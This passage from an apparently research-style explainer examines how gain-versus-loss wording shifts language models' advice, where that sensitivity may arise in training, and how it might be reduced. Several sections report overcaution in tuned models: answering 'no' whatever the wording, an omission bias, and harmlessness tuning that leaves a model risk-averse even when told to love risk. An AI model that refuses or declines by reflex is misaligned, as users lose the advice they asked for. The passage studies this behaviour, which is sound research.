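Someone who writes that an investment has an 80% chance of not paying off may already be looking for a reason not to invest, and a good adviser might take that into account. In Sher and McKenzie's theory, a listener can likewise infer something from a speaker's choice of words. The researchers chose the wording in these scenarios, but the models weren't told that. Zhang and colleagues accept that a change in advice may sometimes be justified when a prompt leaves out the user's preferences.

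The user's worry would justify a change in tone more easily than a higher risk rating, because it doesn't make the startup more likely to fail. As with human labellers, researchers could check whether the models respond to clues about the user by telling the models that the wording was chosen at random.

Two other recent benchmarks deliberately vary such clues. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) pairs positively and negatively worded patient questions, 11,776 in total, about 368 combinations of treatment and condition. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) has over 54,000 questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics, many of which name a right or wrong answer for the model to confirm. Neither benchmark presents the same probability first as a gain and then as a loss. A changed answer may mean that the model is going along with the user's apparent belief, so these benchmarks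 don't measure whether loss wording itself makes advice more cautious.

### Do the same models show both effects?

Loss wording appears to make GPT-4o-mini's advice more cautious, although the model gambled far more often under loss wording in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In the advice experiment, its recommendation changed in 608 of 960 groups. At most 171 changes across all seven models were towards taking the action, so at least 437 of GPT-4o-mini's changes were towards refusing it.

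In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, gain and loss framing hardly affected the choices of some reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's advice changed in about a third of the groups here. The startup prompt gives no payoff, so a model can't compare expected values as it could in that experiment.

The studies compared here used different scenarios, instructions and answer formats. No study appears to have run both designs on the same models. The two effects may also be unrelated, as they seemed to be when Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) tested both kinds of framing on the same people.

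Researchers could use the disease problem to test models directly. In the first test, they would describe only the risky programme, giving either the one-in-three chance that it will save everyone or the two-in-three chance that it will not, and ask whether to adopt it. In the second, they would offer the same model both programmes, worded as lives saved or as deaths. If the escape rule is right, loss wording should make the model less likely to recommend the risky programme in the first test and more likely to choose it in the second.

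Another version of the first test could add that all 600 people will die if nobody acts. Refusing would no longer look like a way to avoid deaths, so the shift towards "no" should weaken or disappear.

### When refusing is the bigger risk

Whether "no" is the cautious answer depends on what happens if the user does nothing. The person considering the startup would keep $8,000 in savings, which is clearly the safer course. But in another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, someone is deciding whether to sign a settlement agreement in a workplace dispute. If they refuse, they may end up in court with no guarantee of winning, so advice against signing could favor the riskier choice.

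In a third scenario, the action is starting a treatment a doctor has recommended for a chronic condition. Declining it avoids the side effects but could let the condition get worse. The shift from "uncertain" to "no" is therefore a shift towards not acting, which is not necessarily less risky.

The user can also change the default by asking about the opposite action. One scenario involves quitting a part-time job to prepare for an important exam. Suppose the person asked instead about keeping the job, and wrote that this had a 40% chance of not leading to a good outcome. If loss wording makes a model less likely to recommend whichever action the question proposes, the model would now be more likely to recommend quitting. A model that answered "no" to both loss-worded questions would be giving contradictory advice rather than cautious advice.

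Whether advice is cautious also depends on the time horizon. Radiation looks safer than surgery to a lung cancer patient worried about dying during treatment, but more patients die within five years of radiation than of surgery. If a model shifts towards radiation after reading mortality figures, its advice lowers the patient's risk of dying in the next few weeks but raises the risk over the next few years.

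### What if a system mostly hears about risks as losses?

Information about risk often comes in loss wording, because incident reports, default rates and lists of side effects count failures. Suppose a company's software carries out an action when a model recommends "yes", rejects it when the model recommends "no", and asks a person when the model is uncertain. If the company's cases resembled these scenarios, changing the reports from gain to loss wording would make the software reject about 20% of cases that it would otherwise have sent to a person. It would also send a person another 10% that it would otherwise have approved.

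Describing every risk as a loss isn't a reliable way to make a system careful, though a developer might welcome this bias toward caution. If the reports also described doing nothing as a certain loss, the problem would start to resemble the disease problem, and the model might favor the risky option. Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure is more promising, since it removed most of the effect in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up.

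The same problem could arise in preference labels from AI judges. If a judge reacted to loss wording as GPT-4o-mini did, its labels would favour refusal when the prompt proposed one action, and the gamble when the alternative was a sure loss. A developer who averaged over both kinds of prompt could find no overall effect of loss wording, even though a reward model trained on the labels had learned both patterns.

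## Does the sensitivity come from preference labels or from earlier training?

Any stage of a language model's training could make its choices depend on wording. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, also called instruction tuning, followed by training on preference labels. Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which rewards them for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics.

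Each of these sources predicts a different result.

| Possible source | When the effect should appear | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text in pretraining | In the base model, before any tuning | A different base model, but not different tuning data |
| Instruction examples | At supervised fine-tuning | Different examples, whatever the base model |
| Preference labels | At preference training | Labels that people gave under another wording |
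| Reasoning training | When the model learns to work through problems | More or less of this training, mainly for choices that a calculation can settle |

More than one source can contribute. Let F be the log-odds of the sure option under gain wording minus its log-odds under loss wording. If the reward model sees the wording and training reaches the best policy, the earlier formula for that policy implies

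F(policy) = F(starting model) + F(labels)/β.

The 63% and 41% from the 1999 meta-analysis give an F of about 0.9. If the starting model and the labellers both have this F, the policy's F will be 1.8 at β = 1 and about 9.9 at β = 0.1. If the labellers don't react to wording at all, the policy will keep the starting model's F of 0.9. We can therefore infer little about the labels from finding a framing effect in a preference-trained model.

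Comparing finished models doesn't help much either, because they differ in every stage of training at once. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave several model families two logically equivalent versions of a scenario. The share choosing one of the options rose from 4.3% in one version to 68.8% in the other, but as the paper notes, an observational comparison can't show whether alignment methods caused this.

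### Why tuning looked like the cause

Early evidence suggested that the sensitivity comes from tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three biases. None of them was framing, but one, the certainty effect, is closely related. People often prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances are divided by four, they tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the ratio between the chances is the same. The bias score is how much the share choosing the $3,000 rises when it becomes certain.

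GPT-3 scored 0.00 on this test. A version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and a later one that added reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral-7B went from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning alone.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.67 appears to come from preference labels, but OpenAI hasn't published the full details of how it trained these models, so other changes may have contributed.

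The pretrained models' low scores are also hard to interpret because the models may not have been responding to the content of the questions. In another test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. When the researchers added a few unrelated choices to the prompt to show the answer format, such as one between a white and a black shirt, pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Tuned Mistral's score also rose with examples, so the two versions may still have differed. Still, pretrained Mistral had evidently learned much of the bias before any tuning. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

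### What happened when researchers swapped the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, revised this account with an experiment they call cross-tuning. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo-7B's developers had used instruction data from Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues between users and an assistant. T5-11B's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each model three times on each dataset, with a different random seed each time to vary chance details such as the order of the examples.

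This gave 12 models. The researchers scored each one on 32 biases, from −1 (the reverse of the human bias) to 1, and treated its scores as the coordinates of a point. The points should cluster by instruction data if that data shaped the biases, and by base model if pretraining did.

The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models that shared one. Grouping models by instruction data gave a difference of only 4%, which wasn't statistically significant. With finer scores for individual scenarios, both groupings were significant, but grouping by base model still gave a clearer separation. The base model also mattered more in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

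The results for framing and loss aversion, however, point in different directions.

| Base model and instruction data | Framing, three seeds | Framing, mean | Loss aversion, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | 0.32 to 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo with Flan | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5 with Flan | −0.06 to 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Framing sensitivity varied with the base model, and every OLMo score was higher than every T5 score. Whether models showed loss aversion varied with the instruction data: those tuned on Tulu-2 did, and those tuned on Flan did not.

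Both patterns are uncertain because the developers' own tuned models don't fit them. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.44 on framing, four times the average of the researchers' copies and close to the OLMo models' scores. The original OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.02 on loss aversion, while the copies averaged 0.19. To save computing power, the researchers had cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained only a small set of added weights, so T5's low framing scores might come from light tuning rather than pretraining. The result for all 32 biases together is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

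The framing scores come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, so they measure attribute framing, not choices between a sure option and a gamble. More importantly, Itzhak and colleagues varied the instruction data but not the preference labels, so their conclusion that pretraining matters more than instruction tuning could be right even if preference labels had a large effect.

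### A bias that people don't share

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a bias that seems to arise after pretraining. They gave moral dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, favouring doing nothing even when acting would help more people.

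The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

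To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been pretrained, and Meta had tuned another as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had extra training on about ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot showed both biases and the other two showed neither.

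This is good evidence that something in Meta's chatbot tuning produced the biases or brought them out. That tuning included instruction examples as well as preference labels, so the evidence doesn't show that the labels were responsible. The pretrained version may also have had a tendency toward these biases that its answers didn't show, as Mistral did with the certainty effect.

Centaur's result makes it unlikely that the "no" bias is a copy of how people themselves choose, since training on millions of human choices should then have strengthened it. The bias could still come from labellers, because they judge an assistant's answer to the dilemma rather than making the choice themselves. They might prefer an assistant that declines to approve of questionable behaviour even if their own moral views are consistent. A labeller who sees the assistant say "no" to one version of a question can't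 know that it also says "no" to the opposite version. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that such ratings aren't enough to detect these biases.

The two studies can both be right. Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with one another, so they measured what makes one tuned model's biases differ from another's. Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after tuning. Tuning in general could bring out biases whose form depends mostly on pretraining. The studies also measured different biases, which need not have the same source.

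### Does anything change at the preference stage?

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo models from several stages of training, so researchers can test the same model just before and after the stage that uses preference pairs.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these checkpoints to track a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at DPO. Reinforcement learning afterwards left it unchanged in one test format and raised it further in the other.

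OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model from the same family, went through the same sequence of training stages but never developed the bias. Its preference pairs compared outputs from a strong and a weak reasoning model on reasoning tasks, whereas the Instruct model's pairs compared chat responses. The content of the preference data therefore probably matters more than the use of DPO. However, the two models also had different fine-tuning examples, which might instead explain the difference.

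This is the best evidence that preference data can create a bias that earlier training didn't. But it concerns harmlessness, which developers deliberately reward, and no developer is trying to teach models to choose the risky option when outcomes are described as deaths.

Other biases build up more gradually. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested the smaller Olmo-3-7B and found that supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the total proportion of bias, to 35.8%. DPO raised it to 46.2% and reinforcement learning to 51.5%. Most of the increase was in what the paper classes as shallow bias, while deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level. These totals don't separate framing from other biases.

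In the closest evidence on risky choices, Ge and colleagues saw no systematic change in Olmo's choices between gambles after DPO, possibly because the preference data contained few choices of this kind. By the formula above, even strongly framed labels can't affect F if hardly any of them concern risk, unless the model generalises from other topics.

### Preference labels can change attitudes to risk

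In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on datasets meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly gave risk-neutral answers. After tuning for all three qualities, it gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time and remained cautious in investment tasks even when told to love risk.

A change in average risk aversion is different from a change in framing sensitivity. As with the information cards, a shift towards the sure option under both wordings can shrink the framing gap while leaving F unchanged. Tuning a very cautious model to be less cautious could widen the gap, making an existing framing effect look new.

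Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested preference labels more directly. They used mathematical formulas to label the preferred lottery in each of many pairs, then trained six models on the labels with DPO. One formula was prospect theory's value function with a reference point of $500, so a $300 prize counted as a $200 loss. On new lotteries, the trained models' choices matched that formula's labels 85% to 93% of the time. The formula itself would have predicted about 95% of the labels correctly, because they included some random variation.

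Preference labels can therefore teach a model to choose as if it had a particular reference point. But this reference point was a fixed sum of money, and every lottery was worded in terms of winnings. In a framing effect, the reference point moves when the wording changes. The experiment could not test for this because it used only one wording.

The effects of training also didn't extend far beyond financial risk. When Wang and colleagues gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about risk in five areas of life, the models differed most in their attitudes to financial risk and much less in their attitudes to health, ethical or social risks. Labels about money might therefore have little effect on how a model answers the disease problem.

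Their study gives another reason to be careful with low bias scores in base models. The best-fitting formula predicted only 70% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's choices, compared with 94% for the instruction-tuned version. A model that chooses erratically will show a small framing gap because nothing affects its choices very consistently.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B with DPO on statements of attitude instead of lotteries. They trained the models to match statements to fictional people, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" to a risk-seeking investor. They then had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts for new characters, and fitted prospect theory to the choices.

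Training moved the parameters in the intended direction for all four types of character, but it changed the parameters for losses much more than the one for gains. For characters who were bold about both, Llama's loss aversion parameter fell from 0.42 to 0.16, while its parameter for gains rose only from 1.208 to 1.213. For characters who were bold about gains but careful about losses, loss aversion rose from 0.53 to 0.74. A value below 1 means that losses count for less than equal gains, so this model still didn't reach ordinary human loss aversion. The changes in OLMo were much smaller.

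This suggests that preference labels can change how a model treats losses without much change in how it treats gains, which is part of what a learned framing effect would require. But the test used real losses, as did the experiment by Ge and colleagues, so it didn't measure sensitivity to different descriptions of the same outcome.

### How to test inheritance directly

It is plausible that models inherit framing sensitivity from preference labels, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this. Preference training can change a model's attitudes to risk and introduce other biases. The missing experiment is to vary the wording that labellers read and measure whether the trained model's sensitivity to framing changes.

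Researchers could do this by extending the reward-model experiment proposed earlier, in which labellers read one wording or the other and compare the same two neutrally worded answers. From one collection of problems, they would build four sets of labels of the same size:

- a gain set, in which every prompt describes lives or money saved;
- a loss set, in which every prompt describes the same outcomes as deaths or money lost;
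- a mixed set, in which half the labellers read each wording and the dataset keeps the wording they read;
- a shuffled set, which has the same problems and labels as the mixed set but assigns the two wordings to the labels at random.

They would train a separate copy of the same starting model on each set, using the same method and β, and test all the copies on new problems in both wordings.

Comparing copies of the model trained on the gain and loss sets would show whether the labellers' framing effect affects the model at all. If people label as they choose, the copy trained on the gain set should recommend the sure option more often. But this difference could be only a change in average risk aversion, because that copy might have learned to prefer sure options under any wording.

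The mixed and shuffled sets test sensitivity itself. They have the same problems, the same balance of wordings and the same number of labels for the sure option, and differ only in whether the wording predicts the label. If the copy trained on the mixed set had a larger F than the copy trained on the shuffled set, it must have learned some of the labellers' sensitivity from the labels. If both copies kept the starting model's F, the sensitivity would have come from earlier training.

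The test problems should include topics absent from training, since Wang and colleagues found limited transfer from money to other risks. The researchers should also vary the sure amount, as in the token experiment, so that a general shift towards caution can't hide the effect of wording.

One training run per set wouldn't be enough. In the cross-tuning experiment, OLMo's framing score ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 across three runs that differed only in their random seed. With that much variation (a standard deviation of 0.18), the researchers would need about 13 runs per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two sets. Repeating these runs with a second base model would let them compare the effects of the labels and pretraining.

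A positive result would show that labels can pass on framing sensitivity, but not that existing models acquired theirs this way. To find out, researchers could take a model with public checkpoints and preference data, such as OLMo, remove the choices about risk from the data, and repeat the preference training from the same checkpoint. If the new model's F matched the original's, the removed labels were not the source of the original's framing effect.

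## What reduces framing sensitivity in labels, judges and policies?

The remedy with the best test result so far rewrites prompts so that the gain and loss versions become the same text. It works only on prompts that state a probability, and it leaves the model unchanged. Better labels or a different training objective could change the model, but nobody appears to have tested either on gain and loss wording. The evidence for them comes from related problems such as paraphrases and simulated biases.

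### Showing labellers both descriptions

The simplest change to labelling is to describe the whole outcome. The description of the sure programme would read "200 people will live and 400 will die" instead of "200 people will be saved". The framing effect disappeared when Druckman tried this.

Giving both numbers can still favor one option. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, much like those who saw only survival figures. Labels collected this way should be consistent, but a developer can't assume they fall halfway between the labels each wording alone would produce.

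The developer could then store each label twice, once with a gain-worded prompt and once with a loss-worded one. Training on both copies would teach the reward model to prefer the same answer under either wording.

This still wouldn't remove any sensitivity that the starting model already had.

### Balancing the wording and measuring the gap

Some projects need one-sided prompts because users write that way. These projects could randomly assign half the labellers to each wording of every item and record which wording each person read. There seems to be no published test of this on AI answers. Balancing the wordings would produce an average of two framed results, not an unframed one, but it would prevent whichever wording the developer's template happens to use from deciding which answer ranks higher.

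The question put to labellers could also be varied, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording it can shift labels. Half the labellers could be asked to pick the safer answer and half the more dangerous one, and the order of the answers could also be varied, as in Huang's yes/no experiment.

To measure the gap, a project can show labellers some items again in the other wording. It should also repeat some items unchanged, because people contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same. Suppose labellers change their answers on 10% of identical repeats and 30% of reworded ones. About 60 repeats of each kind, each from a different person, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per label, those 120 extra labels would cost between $120 and $1,200. The repeats should come well after the originals, so that labellers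 are less likely to remember their first answers.

### Asking people to list pros and cons

Labellers might also be less affected by wording if they listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three medical scenarios. Some students made such a list for each treatment before choosing, while a control group chose without one. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three scenarios, and the students who made lists showed none in those two.

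This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the researchers divided the students evenly between the two conditions and the two wordings, each group had about 25 people. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a framing effect of ordinary size could have persisted despite the lists and gone undetected.

There seems to be no large direct replication. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, a 2018 review of 87 studies, found that 60 interventions were at least partly successful. However, it covers many biases besides framing, and "at least partly" is a weak standard, especially if researchers were less likely to publish failures.

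Statistical training may also help. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Argentine medical students and residents answered a questionnaire before and after lessons in probability and sampling. Several effects shrank, but attribute framing was among the hardest to remove. Some of the improvement could come from seeing the questionnaire twice. The study also uses "framing" broadly, and one question, about whether a large or a small hospital is more likely to report an unusual result, tests understanding of sample size.

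In a labelling project, lists also add time to every item, so it would make sense to reserve them for close calls about risk, where wording probably matters most.

### Discounting labels that look biased

A developer who already has the labels can try to give the biased ones less weight. The Bradley–Terry model can include a rationality parameter, which sets how reliably labellers choose the answer with the higher score. Developers usually fix it at one value for every label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let it vary from label to label. They call it β, but it is a different quantity from the weight of the KL penalty, so b is clearer:

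P(A preferred to B) = σ(b · (r(A) − r(B))).

At b = 1 this is the ordinary rule. At b = 0 the labeller might as well be tossing a coin, so the label has no effect on the scores. The method sets

b = σ(k(θ − D)),

where D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the label. The threshold θ is the value of D at which b falls to 0.5, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of the paper's two tests, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 then gets b = 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets b = 0.05.

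A fairly small difference in the judge's estimates of D can reverse the result of a three-to-one majority. Suppose three labellers prefer a biased answer and one prefers an unbiased answer. Ordinary training would give the biased answer a lead of about 1.1. If the judge assigns D = 0.5 to the three labels and D = 0.3 to the fourth, the unbiased answer leads by about 2.6.

Lowering b equally for every label would not have this effect. The biased answer's best-fitting lead would become 1.1/b, so the biased answer would still be ahead. In the experiments, fixed values of b from 0.1 to 1 all did about equally badly.

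Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels instead of collecting them from people. Each question had one unbiased answer and one biased answer, and by default three out of four labels favoured the biased one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training, it did so 1.8% of the time, and with the adjusted labels, 67.6%. When five out of six labels were biased, the adjusted model still gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

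This larger test included attribute framing. It used all the questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* except those on stereotyping. The smaller test covered eight biases, such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, but not framing.

Success depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise the bias, so the average doesn't show that the method worked for framing. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The judge also pointed the wrong way on some biases. The researchers corrected this using 20 labelled examples of each, which requires knowing which answer is biased.

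In the disease problem, neither answer is, and a judge can't tell from one label whether the wording decided the choice.

A judge that guessed could make matters worse. Suppose it assigned D = 0.5 to the choices people typically make (the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording) and D = 0.3 to the others. With the 1981 percentages, the reward model would favour the gamble by about 2.7 points under gain wording and the sure option by about 2.4 points under loss wording. The model's preference would still depend on the wording, but in the opposite direction from people's.

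A project could set D low for people who chose the same programme under both wordings and high for those who switched. Repeated items would give better estimates.

### Penalising unequal scores

Another approach is to train the reward model on matched wordings and penalise it for scoring them differently. The closest test comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, who used paraphrases instead of gain and loss wording. For a prompt x, an answer y with human rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that answer, they minimised the average of

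(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The left-hand term keeps the score close to the human rating. The right-hand term, weighted by α = 10, penalises a difference in score between the answer and its paraphrase. Without the left-hand term, a reward model could avoid this penalty by giving every answer the same score.

They then tested how often the reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score, on the original texts and after up to 28 kinds of alteration that should not have changed the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks.

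| Test prompts | Original texts, standard training | Original texts, with penalty | Altered texts, standard training | Altered texts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original texts by two to six points but raised it on the altered ones in every category except safety. It also kept accuracy more stable than adding the paraphrases as extra training examples did. When the researchers used the two reward models to select or train on answers, an AI judge preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons.

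Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the answers because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early trials. This is discouraging for reducing framing sensitivity, since the gain or loss wording is often in the prompt.

With reworded prompts, the penalty would also need to apply to the difference between two answers' scores, because only these differences matter. A strong penalty would force the reward model to keep the difference between the sure programme and the gamble the same under both wordings. In a balanced dataset with the 1981 percentages, 47% of labels favour the sure programme, so the gamble would score 0.12 higher. If the starting model had no preference, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would recommend the gamble 77% of the time under either wording.

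If 60% of the dataset used gain wording instead, 52% of labels would favour the sure programme, and the policy would recommend it 69% of the time. The penalty makes the policy consistent across wordings, but the mix of wordings in the dataset determines how often it recommends each programme. Developers would therefore need to balance the wording before applying the penalty.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording a written goal affects models that watch a robot and score its progress towards that goal. With the most extensive rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same behaviour both a failing and a passing score in 61% of cases.

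Jeung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to score robots, with a penalty on the variance of its scores across wordings. Its contradiction rate across those wordings fell from 20% to 5.7%. Much of this drop may have come from learning to score robots at all, because the 20% was measured before any of this training. RoboReward-4B, a similarly sized model that another team had trained to score robots, had a contradiction rate of 8.6%.

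The researchers also averaged a model's scores over five rewordings of each goal. This reduced contradictions and errors without retraining but didn't eliminate them, and it multiplied the number of times the model had to run.

Developers can train AI judges in a similar way. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge for choosing the same answer when the two answers swap places and penalises it when the choice changes. The method also rewards correct answers. For polarity framing, the consistency reward would instead be for switching from "yes" to "no" when the question is negated. For the disease problem, there would be no correct answer to reward, and a judge could receive the full consistency reward by always choosing the gamble.

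### Rewriting the probability

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies that need no training, using the 32 conversational scenarios and three models from their follow-up on advice. One is probability canonicalization, which puts both complementary probabilities into a standard sentence. In the startup example, the gain and loss prompts would both contain a sentence such as:

> The probability of a positive outcome is 20%, and the probability of no positive outcome is 80%.

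The other remedy leaves the user's sentence unchanged and adds an instruction for the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice, and to base its recommendation on those probabilities and the facts, not on positive or negative phrasing.

Without either remedy, the recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 34.2% of matched pairs. The instruction reduced this to 22.8%, and canonicalization reduced it to 6.7%. Loss wording raised risk ratings by an average of 0.36 points without either remedy, 0.15 with the instruction, and about zero with canonicalization.

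Canonicalization replaces the original sentence with a standard one, which makes the gain and loss prompts identical. The 6.7% is therefore just the rate at which the models give different answers to the same text, and it closely matches the 7.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured when they repeated prompts unchanged. Canonicalization removes the difference in wording without making the models less sensitive to it.

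This makes canonicalization a reliable fix where it applies. Unlike the information cards, it adds no new reasons for or against an option. But the standard sentence is itself one particular wording, which puts success before failure. Reversing that order would show whether the advice still depends on presentation. Zhang and colleagues also note that advice can be consistent and still be bad.

Outside an experiment, software would have to find the probability in the user's message, identify the event it refers to and work out the complement. A mistake at any step could give the model false information, which is worse than a one-sided description.

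The instruction is easier to use, but a model may not follow it well, and warnings about bias can backfire. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested such warnings on three language models. The warnings made the models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options, but reduced accuracy by 4.4% on judgment tasks such as anchoring and sunk costs. The study also altered the models' internal activations as they ran, which reduced biased responses by 26–32% but lowered one model's general abilities by up to 19 percentage points. These experiments didn't test gain and loss wording, so they are mainly a reason to check any warning before relying on it.

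### Asking the model to reframe the question

*DeFrame* describes a method that doesn't need a stated probability. The model answers a question, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. It compares the two versions to write a short guideline for answering both fairly, then uses it to revise its first answer. This takes four model calls instead of one.

The method targets social bias. In one test, models read short scenarios about two people from different groups and answer a question such as which of them did something wrong. The scenarios don't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown", but a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. Across eight models, the method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by an average of 92%.

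The rewriting step accounted for only part of this. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to revise its answer reduced the difference for questions about disability from 12.3 to 2.1 points, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. For questions about gender, revision alone increased the difference from 3.9 to 5.1 points, and the full method reduced it only to 2.5.

These tests are also easier than the disease problem because a model can avoid showing bias under either framing by always answering "unknown", whereas someone choosing between two programmes has to pick one. The method might make a model's advice more consistent only by making it answer "uncertain" more often, which wouldn't help a user who needs a recommendation. It could still be worth testing on risky choices, because a model that rewrites "200 saved" as "400 die" has to consider both descriptions before it answers.

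### When should the wording make no difference?

The main objection to these remedies is that a difference in scores between wordings may be worth keeping. If labellers respond to information in the wording, or to a real value it brings out, forcing equal scores discards what they noticed. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016) discusses attempts to let frames have some influence on rational choice while limiting which frame-dependent choices count as rational.

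A version of this objection applies to Horter and colleagues, whose method lets an AI judge overrule people's choices. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. That reply is stronger for the sunk cost fallacy than for framing, because researchers still dispute whether framing effects are mistakes.

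When two prompts state complementary probabilities of the same event over the same period, a model that gives them different risk ratings is making a mistake. Training can safely penalise this, especially if the wording comes from a developer's template.

The requirement is less safe when the baseline is unclear. "This plan saves 200 jobs" and "under this plan, 400 jobs will go" describe the same outcome only if 600 jobs are at risk and all of them would disappear without the plan. If the prompt doesn't establish this, a reader can reasonably respond differently to the two sentences. Similarly, a treatment's five-year survival rate and its risk of death during surgery measure different outcomes, even though one sounds like a gain and the other like a loss.

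Open-ended text is harder still, because rewording often changes the meaning. Jeung and colleagues had people check 210 robot instructions that a model had reworded, and the checkers flagged 25 (12%) as not equivalent to the original. A panel of three AI models caught 24 of those 25 but also rejected 17 that the people had accepted. Training on the faulty pairs would teach a reward model to ignore real differences. Robot instructions are short and concrete, so errors would probably be more common when rewording a long message from a patient.

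When a patient's wording reveals a fear, a developer could require the model to state the same risk as it would under the opposite wording but let its tone vary. Whether the recommendation to the lung cancer patient should also vary depends on whether the patient cares more about surviving the operation than about living longer afterwards. The wording is weak evidence of that, so the assistant could ask.
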